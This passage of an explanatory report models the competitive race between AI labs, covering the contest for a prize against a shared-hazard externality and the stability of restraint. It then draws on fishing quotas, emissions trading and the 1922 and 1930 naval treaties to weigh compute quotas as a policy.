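
In the table, the contest seems to account for nearly all of the extra risk. When the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to its level under the common rule. The hazard externality seems to account for only the last 6 points.

Removing the two forces in the other order gives a different answer. If each lab first has to take into account all the danger it adds, while still competing for the prize, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for 39 percent of the 69-point gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

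The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab gains 2.75 percent from arriving a month earlier, and because it counts only a third of the danger, the hurdle is three times that gain. Without the contest, the private gain falls to 0.25 percent, so the hurdle is low even after tripling. Without the externality, the gain remains 2.75 percent but is no longer tripled. Either change alone removes most of the race, so most of the reduction is attributed to whichever comes first. A policy against the contest could achieve 91 percent of the reduction by itself, and a policy against the externality could achieve 61 percent by itself, not just the remaining 9 percent.

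The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent. The common rule then lowers that chance to about 4 percent, and a racing lab requires only 1.7 percent a month to wait.

| Share of the gap that removing the contest closes | 75 percent chance at full speed | 25 percent chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
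| Contest removed first | 91 | 69 |
| Contest removed second | 39 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders | 65 | 44 |

At the lower level of danger, the externality accounts for more than half of the extra speed on average. This is because of how Gan sets the strength of the contest. He assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, works out how high the hurdle must be for them to do so, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the externality cannot explain. When AI is less dangerous, labs have less reason to hold back, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. Below a chance of about 11.8 percent, discounting and the externality alone would push labs past 50 percent, so no contest is needed.

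That last result matters because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. But the surveys cover the future in general, while his figure applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens, so it should be higher. Anyone who still puts the figure below 12 percent should conclude that competition between labs is the wrong problem to target.

### Where the numbers come from

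These results depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on its own judgment. The group also judged that strict safety regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, and Gan uses that figure to work out how fast safety researchers learn. He chose the discount rate and the size of the prize himself.

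The research share of 50 percent is also an assumption, though there is a little evidence to compare it with. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the lab's accounts for 2026. That spending would include safety research and internal use as well as capability research, so the true share could still be 50 percent or less, but it is unlikely to be very low.

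Doubling the full-speed takeoff period from 18 to 36 months hardly changes the comparison, and the contest still explains 69 percent of the gap on average. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, Gan cannot find a contest strength that would make labs settle at 50 percent. If he keeps the strength from the 18-month version, the labs race harder, at 95 percent, the most the model allows.

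Gan lists further limits of the model. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it cannot speed up if it falls behind or slow down if it is far ahead. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. It also assumes that the labs are identical and that safety researchers learn faster only when they have a larger share of the chips, not when they have more chips. Finally, it excludes danger after the takeoff period, on the assumption that an extremely capable AI still under control could help keep its successors safe. If that assumption is wrong, including the later danger might make a slow path look better or worse than it does here.

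Even allowing for these doubts, any lab that shares the danger with others and gains customers by being early will require a larger safety gain to delay by a month than the labs would require as a group. The size of that difference is a matter of judgment.

### More labs, and less for each

The number of labs affects both parts of the hurdle. An extra lab lowers the share of the danger it creates that each lab takes into account, and gives each lab one more rival to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Small changes in the hurdle can greatly change the share of compute that labs devote to research, which rises from 11 percent with two labs to the 95 percent limit with four.

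Gan's figures assume that the industry's total danger stays the same however many labs share it. If each additional lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may do less research as the field grows, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute, whereas here the industry has a fixed pool of resources and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

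In their model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a firm that withdrew alone would still suffer any catastrophe, as in the earlier example of three labs racing at a loss. This would explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster.

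The critical number of firms also matters for rationing compute. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources may make AGI safer, because firms use some of them for precautions. A compute quota in such a market could therefore reduce safety work as well as speed. Gan's calculations do not capture this effect, because he fixes the safety share in advance.

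The two models differ on how much one careful firm can slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, while Gan finds that they slow down only partially.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

A more pessimistic argument is that the danger does not affect the decision to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to AGI in which failure would harm every player. Because this harm is in every player's payoff, it cancels out when a player compares arriving first with arriving second.

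In a made-up example, first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each player. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins, each player's expected loss from it is 300. First place is then worth −200 and second place −280. Racing is better by 80, and it would still be better by 80 if the chance of catastrophe were 90 percent.

But this argument works only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whether the player races or holds back. If holding back lowered it from 30 to 20 percent, second place would be worth 20 − 200, or −180, and a selfish player would hold back. The argument therefore holds for a player who is sure that a rival will build the same system just as dangerously and just as soon, but not in general. Each of Gan's three labs still counts a third of the danger it adds. With many more labs, that fraction would approach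 zero and the catastrophe would cancel out.

A lab's caution may also change what its rival does. Labs in Gan's model cannot respond to each other during the race, but the other important models of 2026 are about what happens when they can.

### When racing and restraint are both stable

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model with the moving safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. Safety advances at a speed g, which is slower than that maximum. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit its rival adds.

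The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger with one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make the losses from racing equal to those under the actual, changing rate.

If both firms race, each adds capability faster by 1 − g than if both pace, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit outweighs the danger to the firms themselves, so both prefer that they both race. When the hazard is higher, both would earn more if they both paced.

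A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up its own growth, worth (1 − g)α, and gets nothing in return. Racing therefore remains its best reply to a racing rival until the effective hazard exceeds that higher level. This leaves three regions. The table's figures come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which safety moves at half the firms' top speed, α is 2 and β is 1.

| Effective hazard | What can last | What an agreement to slow down would offer the firms |
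|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Nothing, since both earn more by racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | A way out of a race that neither wants |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not a race at all costs | Less, since a leader would slow down even if its rival did not |

In the middle region, both firms pace if each expects the other to pace, and both race if each expects a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, close to the top of the region. A firm with a small lead holds back until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This loss is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep both firms racing.

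The middle region exists because of β, the profit that one firm's progress takes from the other. If β were zero, the two boundaries would coincide and there would be no race that both firms wanted to escape. Gan calls the same force the contest.

Pacing also has to start in time, because a limit that would have held early in the race might not hold later. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, even under the strategy that otherwise supports restraint. Safety would take so long to catch up, and the firm would be exposed for so much of that time, that waiting is no longer worth it.

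### What rivals cannot see

Restraint in the middle region depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. But AI companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that each firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, and that its rival sees them only then.

A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before anyone responds. If safety moves at half of top speed and the lag is six months, the firm would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it would keep that lead even if its rival then raced too. A longer lag increases the gain from cheating. Racing is stable at any lag, but for hazards below the upper boundary, pacing can last only up to a certain lag, beyond which both firms expect to do better by cheating.

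The proposed remedy is to place an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, inside the company, where it could reveal what a lab has built before the lab releases it. But a firm would still be deterred from racing only by the threat that its rival would race too, so punishing a cheat would start the race the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, suggests that openness has limits. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from developing new capabilities, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a specific point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will want to stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster is certain.

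If each firm thinks its rival is likely never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when firms learn quickly whether the other has stopped. With a moderate amount of trust, better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first.

### What an exclusion right would have to change

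How an exclusion right affects the race depends on which of the two forces it changes. A licence for the first lab to reach a milestone would strengthen the contest by making the prize larger and arriving first more decisive. In Gan's calculations, doubling the effect of a head start pushes three labs to the 95 percent limit on research, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising the prize's share of the industry's value from a half to three quarters has the same result.

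A right that made the prize smaller or less dependent on speed would slow the labs down. In Gan's model, cutting the prize's share from a half to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, slightly better than going from three labs to two. Guaranteeing each lab part of the market, whenever it arrived, would be one way to shrink the prize. That might raise prices for customers, a loss that the model leaves out. And if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main scenario assumes, removing the contest would solve less of the problem, because the labs would still ignore the harm they do to one another.

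Quotas on research compute limit speed directly, so nobody needs to know which force is stronger. If they bind every lab, they can produce the same slow path as the common rule. Immediate publication of all findings would also do so in theory, by removing both forces. Quotas are hard to enforce because they leave both forces in place. At the pace of the common rule, a lab that secretly finished a month early would gain 2.75 percent of its expected payoff from earlier income and better odds, while the danger it added would lower that payoff by about 0.08 percent. To deter this, the penalty for exceeding a quota, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, would have to be larger than the difference.

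## What did tradable quotas do for fishing and pollution?

No government has yet used quotas to slow AI labs, but many have used them to limit overfishing and air pollution. Fishing is the closer comparison, because crews raced one another for the same fish. Power stations had no such race, since one plant's emissions didn't stop another from burning coal. The pollution schemes are more useful as evidence about caps and permit markets.

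### A year's halibut in two days

Managers used to protect Pacific halibut, a large flatfish caught off Alaska, by limiting the fleet's total catch for the year and closing the season once the boats reached the limit. No boat had its own share, so a crew's income depended on how much it caught before the closure. Good prices attracted more and stronger boats, which reached the limit sooner, so managers kept shortening the season. It lasted about 125 days in 1975, about 25 in 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s, when thousands of boats took part.

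The *Los Angeles Times* (1992) described two 24-hour openings in one year, on June 8 and September 9. In the last years of this system, the fleet landed its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days, according to *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, a page by the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for fishing quotas. Fishermen called the openings derbies. In *Once Prone To Danger On The High Seas, New System Protects Alaska Fishermen* (Jiang, 2015), Clem Tillion, who fished for decades, said that crews went out on derby days whatever the weather, even if they were ill or the boat was in poor shape. With two openings a year, a crew that waited for a storm to pass could miss half its season.

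The total catch limit left fish in the sea, but Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) point out in *Slowing the race to fish* that such a limit "does nothing to undo the incentives to race" and can make the race worse.

In 1995 the United States introduced individual quotas for halibut off Alaska. Each holder could use or sell a percentage of the annual catch limit. If the limit is 40 million pounds, someone with 0.1 percent may land 40,000 pounds at any time in the season. The 1995 season ran from March 15 to November 15, and NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) lists seasons of about eight months in later years. Off Washington, Oregon and California, where fishermen had no such quotas, halibut fishing in 1995 was still limited to one-day openings. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1995), boats there would probably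 exceed the area's limit in the first ten hours.

The halibut season grew from days to months even though there was less to catch. The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC, 1995), a joint American and Canadian body, reported that the population was still declining and that the 1995 catch was the lowest in 11 years.

### Did quotas save the fish?

Economists call arrangements like the halibut quotas "catch shares." Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested whether slowing the race this way also protects fish. They gathered catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted individual tradable quotas by the end of that period. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest recorded catch. By 2003, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed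 by this definition. The rate among fisheries with quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

Governments had introduced quotas mainly in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, where fisheries may have been healthier or better run to begin with. To address this selection problem, Costello and colleagues compared quota fisheries only with others in the same ecosystem, or with others that caught the same or related species. They also compared each fishery with its own past. Outside the quota systems, the proportion of collapsed fisheries rose by about half a percentage point a year. Each year under quotas offset most or all of that rise, reducing it by 0.37 to 0.54 points depending on how fisheries were matched. Costello and colleagues calculate that only 9 percent of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all of them had switched to quotas in 1970.

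Their replies deal with differences in region and species better than with differences in government. A country that can run a quota system can probably also count fish and punish poachers. The comparison also tests two policies at once. In a quota system, each holder has a share of a catch limit set by scientists, while many of the other fisheries must have had no effective limit. The halved rate of collapse may therefore be due more to the limit than to the shares.

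Data from individual American fisheries support this suspicion. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) gives average stocks before and after quotas were introduced. The stock of red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico was two and a half times as large afterwards, but managers had also cut the total catch limit by almost 30 percent when the quotas began. Sablefish off the West Coast and red king crab in Alaska's Bristol Bay had some of the worst derbies in the country. Quotas replaced them with much longer seasons, yet the average stocks were 17 and 22 percent smaller afterwards. Stocks also rise and fall for natural reasons, so these figures do not show that quotas harmed the sablefish or the crab, but they do show that a race can slow without the stock recovering.

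### Did the race slow down?

In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not adopted them at the time. They then compared how each pair's catch was spread over the year before and after the change. This is stronger than comparing one fishery with its own past, because a rise in fuel prices or a bad winter should affect both fisheries in a pair. On average, crews with catch shares took about one month longer to land 80 percent of the year's catch, according to Birkenbach in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*.

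Not every fishery followed the average. Several hardly changed, in some cases because earlier rules had already spread out their seasons, and in a few the season became shorter. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), describes a New England example in which the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened. Her explanation is that crews with quotas for several species may catch the cheaper ones quickly, to leave time to fish more carefully for the valuable ones.

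A longer season should also raise prices, because boats no longer have to land a year's fish in the same week and sell much of it frozen. The evidence for this is weaker. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues (2023) found that prices rose for some species, especially those that sell well fresh, and fell for others.

### Fishing in dangerous weather

The comparison with AI depends most on whether slowing a race makes it safer. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied how often West Coast sablefish boats set out in high winds. The main season lasted 5 to 10 days in the late 1990s and grew to several months after individual quotas began in 2001. The rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) reports that the rate of safety incidents in the Coast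 Guard's records for this fishery also fell, by 87 percent.

The wind figure is better evidence about incentives, because better survival suits or training could reduce accidents even if crews took the same risks, and Congress had made safety training and emergency equipment compulsory in 1988. Equipment and training could also help explain Jiang's report that no one had died on the job in Alaska's commercial fisheries in 2015 up to late November. A captain's decision to stay in port on a windy day has less to do with equipment, and it matters for safety because severe weather contributed to about four in five fatal fishing-vessel accidents on the West Coast between 2000 and 2009.

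Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan extended the study to eight fisheries. Where they could, they compared each one with a similar fishery that had kept its old rules. The table shows their results.

| Fishery | Season in days, before and after quotas | Boats, before and after quotas | Change in rate of trips on high-wind days |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 to 214 | 152 to 91 | Down about 40 percent |
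| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 to 229 | 188 to 72 | Down about 44 percent |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 to 93 | 243 to 70 | No clear change |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 to 365 | 240 to 232 | Down about 35 percent (with grouper and tilefish) |
| Gulf of Mexico grouper and tilefish | 365 to 365 | 550 to 324 | Down about 35 percent (with red snapper) |
| Atlantic scallops (small-boat fleet) | 365 to 365 | 285 to 128 | Down about 24 percent |
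| Pacific whiting | 161 to 199 | 34 to 23 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 to 365 | 114 to 77 | Up more than 50 percent |

The estimate for sablefish is about half of the 79 percent in the earlier study, so the estimated effect depends on the method. The crab results are less certain than the others because Pfeiffer and colleagues found no suitable comparison fishery.

The exceptions arose because crews also wanted to fish for other species. King crab crews had 93 days instead of four or five, but wanted to finish before starting on snow crab. Many whiting boats had to leave for Alaska, where the summer pollock season opens in June. The trawl fleet had never had a derby, because managers had limited each boat's catch in every two-month period, which spread the fishing through the year. When quotas replaced those limits, crews packed their groundfish trips into less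 time. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that some did so to make room for crab, shrimp and salmon, which had no individual quotas. A secure share removes the reason to hurry only if its holder isn't also competing for something else. An AI lab with a guaranteed share of training compute might likewise keep rushing to win customers before its rivals do or to stay ahead of labs abroad.

### Fewer boats and discarded fish

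Critics of catch shares object that they concentrate fishing in fewer hands. The table partly supports this, since the number of boats fell in all eight fisheries and by more than two thirds in the king crab fishery. Part of the reduction was intentional, because the old fleets were far larger than the catch required, and the number of boats doesn't show how many owners remained. But crews on the boats that left lost work. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the savings came from this consolidation and might not benefit the whole fishing community.

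Managers can limit concentration, with some loss of efficiency. No one may own more than 5 percent of the scallop quota, and a sablefish boat may carry at most three permits. In the crab fisheries, about 11 percent of the catch limit goes to groups of villages in western Alaska. Birkenbach notes that the Pacific groundfish programme has rules meant to prevent the consolidation that occurred in New England.

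The way governments hand out quotas can also start a new race. Scallop fishermen expected a future programme to give shares to boats with a record of fishing, so more boats joined the fishery to build up a record. The small-boat fleet grew from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006. Managers responded with a cut-off date that denied shares to most boats that had entered from 2004 to 2007. This kept those boats from profiting, but it could not replace the scallops they had already caught.

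The criticism that quotas encourage discarding is harder to assess. If only landed fish count against a quota, a crew has a reason to throw back small or damaged fish and save its quota for more valuable ones, and many of the discarded fish die. But derbies cause waste too, because a crew in a hurry has little time to avoid unwanted species. Among Gulf red snapper, discard deaths were already high before quotas. One remedy is to count discarded fish against the quota, as the West Coast groundfish trawl programme does by putting observers on the boats. The quota then limits the fish killed instead of the fish sold, but the observers add a cost.

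### A market in sulphur

In 1990 Congress adopted a similar scheme for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. In such cap-and-trade schemes, the government fixes the total number of permits and lets holders buy and sell them. Each permit, or allowance, covered one ton. The programme began in 1995 with about 110 of the dirtiest power plants and expanded in 2000 to nearly all large plants that burned fossil fuels. The eventual cap was about 9 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. The government gave most allowances away, largely in proportion to how much fuel each plant had burned in the 1980s, a practice called grandfathering.

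Trading can lower the cost of meeting a pollution cap, but the cap alone determines the amount of pollution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two plants must together cut 20 tons, and that cutting a ton costs the first plant $100 and the second $500. If each cuts 10 tons, the total cost is $6,000. If the first cuts all 20 and sells its spare permits to the second, the total cost is $2,000, and pollution still falls by 20 tons.

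Power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while they produced about a quarter more electricity from coal. The cap caused only part of this fall. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport, so some plants would have switched to it anyway. But compliance with the cap was almost complete, because devices in the chimneys measured the gas continuously and the penalties were heavy. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed paid a fine many times the price of a permit, and the excess was deducted from its permits for the following year.

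The programme counted every ton of pollution equally, although a ton released upwind of a large city harms more people than one released over empty plains. Trading could therefore legally move pollution to places where it did more damage. In the early years, when the programme covered only some plants, a utility might also have met its obligations by generating more power at plants outside it. Economists call this leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to people, places or inputs that the restriction does not cover. Congress foresaw the problem and wrote rules against it.

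The government can reduce or cancel these allowances and American fishing quotas without paying the holders, so neither is property in the full sense. This power lets the government tighten a cap when new evidence arrives, but it gives holders who expect cancellation less reason to conserve for the future.

### Too many permits in Europe

In 2005 the European Union started its Emissions Trading System for carbon dioxide, which covered power stations and heavy industry. National governments handed out most of the first permits free. The governments had poor records of past emissions and relied partly on companies' own forecasts, which gave companies a reason to overstate their needs. In 2006 the first verified figures showed that companies held more permits than they needed. The price fell from about 30 euros a tonne to almost nothing by the end of 2007, partly because the first permits could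 not be used after that year.

A second surplus followed the financial crisis of 2008, when factories produced less but the number of permits stayed the same. Companies could also meet part of their obligations with cheap credits for projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus was about 2 billion permits, more than a year's emissions, and a permit cost around 5 euros, which gave firms little reason to invest in cleaner plants.

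The EU repaired the system by making permits scarcer. Since 2019 a reserve has taken surplus permits off the market. Lawmakers also made the cap shrink faster, raising the annual cut from 1.74 percent to 2.2 percent in 2021 and 4.3 percent in 2024. The price of a permit briefly passed 100 euros in 2023.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, says that covered emissions have now fallen by roughly 47 percent. That matches the European Commission's figure for 2023, measured against 2005, but the Commission's figure for 2024 was about 50 percent. Christoph attributes the fall to regulators tightening the cap, but much of it came from other causes, including the recession, subsidies for wind and solar power, and a switch from coal to gas. The early years are better evidence of a cap's effect. When there were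 more permits than emissions, the market worked smoothly but gave companies hardly any reason to reduce pollution.

Leakage here would mean steel or cement makers moving production to countries without a carbon price. The EU has tried to prevent it by giving exposed industries free permits, which weakens the pressure on them to cut emissions. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods must now also pay for the carbon released in making them, starting with goods that arrived in 2026. Studies of the early years found that little industry moved abroad, but this is only modestly reassuring because permits were then cheap and often free.

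### Cap, share and trade

The halibut derby capped the total catch but didn't divide it into individual shares, and the crews raced. Two other fisheries help separate the effects of each part of a quota system.

For several years, sablefish fishermen worked under two sets of rules each year. Congress banned new individual quota programmes in 1996, so managers kept a short main season in which the boats raced. Each boat had its own limit from 1997, but the season was too short for the fleet to catch the full amount, so crews still had to hurry. Later in the year managers held a "mop-up" season, in which each boat received a fixed share of the remaining fish and had plenty of time to catch it. The rate of trips on high-wind days was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons. Owners could not yet combine several permits on one boat, so crews became more careful without the fleet consolidating.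 The mop-up shares were small, often enough for only one or two trips, which made it easy to wait for good weather.

Scallop boats went through the stages in a different order. At first anyone could fish. In 2008 and 2009 only qualifying boats could, and the fleet shared a limit each quarter. Individual quotas followed in 2010. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated that the extra revenue a crew had to expect before setting out on a windy day was about $2,300 at first, $1,500 under the shared limit and $6,000 under individual quotas. The drop from $2,300 to $1,500 is small, and many boats left the fishery at the same time. Even so, the estimates fit the halibut pattern, in which crews lose more by missing a day under a cap without shares and lose little by waiting once they have individual shares.

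A cap limits the total damage if regulators set it low enough, and individual shares remove much of the reason to hurry. Trading reduces the cost of meeting the cap and tends to leave fewer permit holders. For AI, the gain from trading is the least certain of these benefits. A power station buys a permit because cutting pollution would cost it more, but a lab might buy a compute permit either because it could use the chips well or to keep them from a rival.

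### Could it work for AI?

Regulators can count compute, which is the easiest test for a quota unit to pass. Christoph argues that compute is a better unit than carbon, because cloud companies already record and bill its use by the hour. But he concedes that "compute is not harm". A chip is only an input, whereas a tonne of sulphur dioxide does damage itself and each halibut landed leaves one fewer in the sea.

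Fisheries managers limited inputs long before they tried individual quotas. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe how managers restricted the number of licences, then the length and power of boats, the amount of gear and the size of crews. Owners responded each time by spending more on whatever the rules still allowed. A catch quota avoids this problem because a better boat does not entitle its owner to land more fish. A compute permit is closer to a limit on engine size than to a catch quota, because labs can still improve their algorithms.

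A compute cap that was set too high would probably start to limit labs sooner than Europe's emissions cap limited polluters. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan's model assumes, labs would reach a cap set 50 percent above current use in about three and a half months. Better algorithms could then weaken the cap again by letting labs do more with the same number of permits.

Crews with quotas also benefit from leaving fish in the sea, because they can expect more fish later and their quotas gain value as the stock grows. The safety margin can regrow too, but no lab owns a share of it that it could later sell for more. Discoveries cannot be undone, and in this respect capability research is more like emitting carbon dioxide, which stays in the air after emissions stop, than like a season's fishing.

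A handful of labs would be easier to inspect than thousands of halibut boats, but each lab could move the price of permits by itself. The 23 Pacific whiting boats have managed with quotas, so a small number of users does not rule out the approach. However, those boats are not competing for a single prize that one of them might keep.

All these schemes relied on a government that could enforce them. In 1976 the United States claimed control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its coast and shut out foreign fleets, long before it divided the halibut among its own boats. Halibut also cross the Canadian border, and the two countries manage them through a joint commission, so a shared resource does not always need a single government. But Canada and the United States were close allies negotiating over one kind of fish, and each could see the other's boats. The United States and China lack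 those advantages in AI.

The greatest difference between these cases and AI may be how harm grows. If a halibut fleet exceeds its limit by 5 percent, managers can lower the next year's limit. Europe left its carbon surplus in place for years, which made the climate somewhat worse but still left time to correct it. If the danger from AI begins at a threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that exceeded its quota there might leave no later chance to make up for it. If the danger rises more gradually, as in Gan's model, even an imperfectly enforced quota would reduce it, though a breach late in the race would do far more harm than the same breach near the start.

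## What happened when states divided up warships and nuclear material?

Fishing crews and power stations kept to their quotas partly because a government could punish them if they did not. Rival states answer to no such authority, so a state will respect its quota only as long as it prefers the agreement to open competition. Even so, the leading naval powers set quotas for battleships in 1922, and since 1946 several arrangements have determined who may own or use fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or reactor.

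### Five navies and a ratio

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States planned larger fleets. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by asking them to stop building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. He also named ships to scrap and proposed a ratio of 10:10:6 for American, British and Japanese tonnage. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, this ratio became the basis for the negotiations.

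The ratio was a form of grandfathering, since Hughes based it on existing fleets. Japan wanted 7 but accepted 6 after the others agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which would make it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute adds that American codebreakers had read Japanese cables and knew what Tokyo would need in order to agree. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says another reason Japan agreed was that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

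The quotas in the table come from the treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the series Foreign Relations of the United States. The French and Italian figures for ships kept are in metric tons, which are slightly smaller than the tons used for the other figures.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Long-term quota | Quota for aircraft carriers |
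|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, recounts that Japan nearly upset the bargain by refusing to scrap the new battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren's donations had helped to pay for. In return for letting Japan keep it, the Americans completed two more battleships and the British gained the right to build two new ones, while Japan scrapped more of its older ships.

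The treaty measured quotas in tons of "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no country could start building one for ten years, apart from the agreed exceptions. Unlike sulphur permits, the quotas could not be sold, and the treaty prohibited giving or selling warships to another navy. A market would have let the richest country buy the superiority that the ratio was supposed to prevent.

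Each power had six months to remove the guns, turrets and ammunition from the ships on its scrap list, and another year to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. Counting ships still under construction or only planned, the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to arms control specialist Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government told the others the dates and dimensions of its new ships, which was probably enough for battleships, since they take years to build and are hard to hide.

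### The ships that the treaty left out

The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies treated the maximum as the standard design, and the history page *Treaty Cruiser* describes a new race to build cruisers of that type. Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the 1920s as the United States and Japan combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruiser numbers because the British wanted more cruisers than the Americans would accept and Japan wanted a better ratio.

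The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally set totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936 and removed nine more from service (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps). Japan again wanted 70 percent of the American total. It got 69.75 percent in the smaller ship types combined, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To make this acceptable, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have about 72 percent of the American strength in 1935 and its share would fall only later. Labs or states that cannot agree on their final shares of compute could use timing in the same way.

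Designers also exploited exemptions from the limits. The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats under that weight and armed them like much larger ships. One of these, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of its crew. Japan also declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons when they were much heavier, and no inspector could check their weight. The quotas gave designers a reason to put more fighting power into each permitted ton, sometimes at the expense of safety. A lab under a compute quota might likewise cut testing to get more capability out of each permitted chip.

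The treaty limited aircraft carriers, but it classed the existing ones as experimental and let each country convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan each converted two, and Japan's, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had been strictest about battleships, which had dominated the previous generation of naval planning.

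### Did the quotas slow the race?

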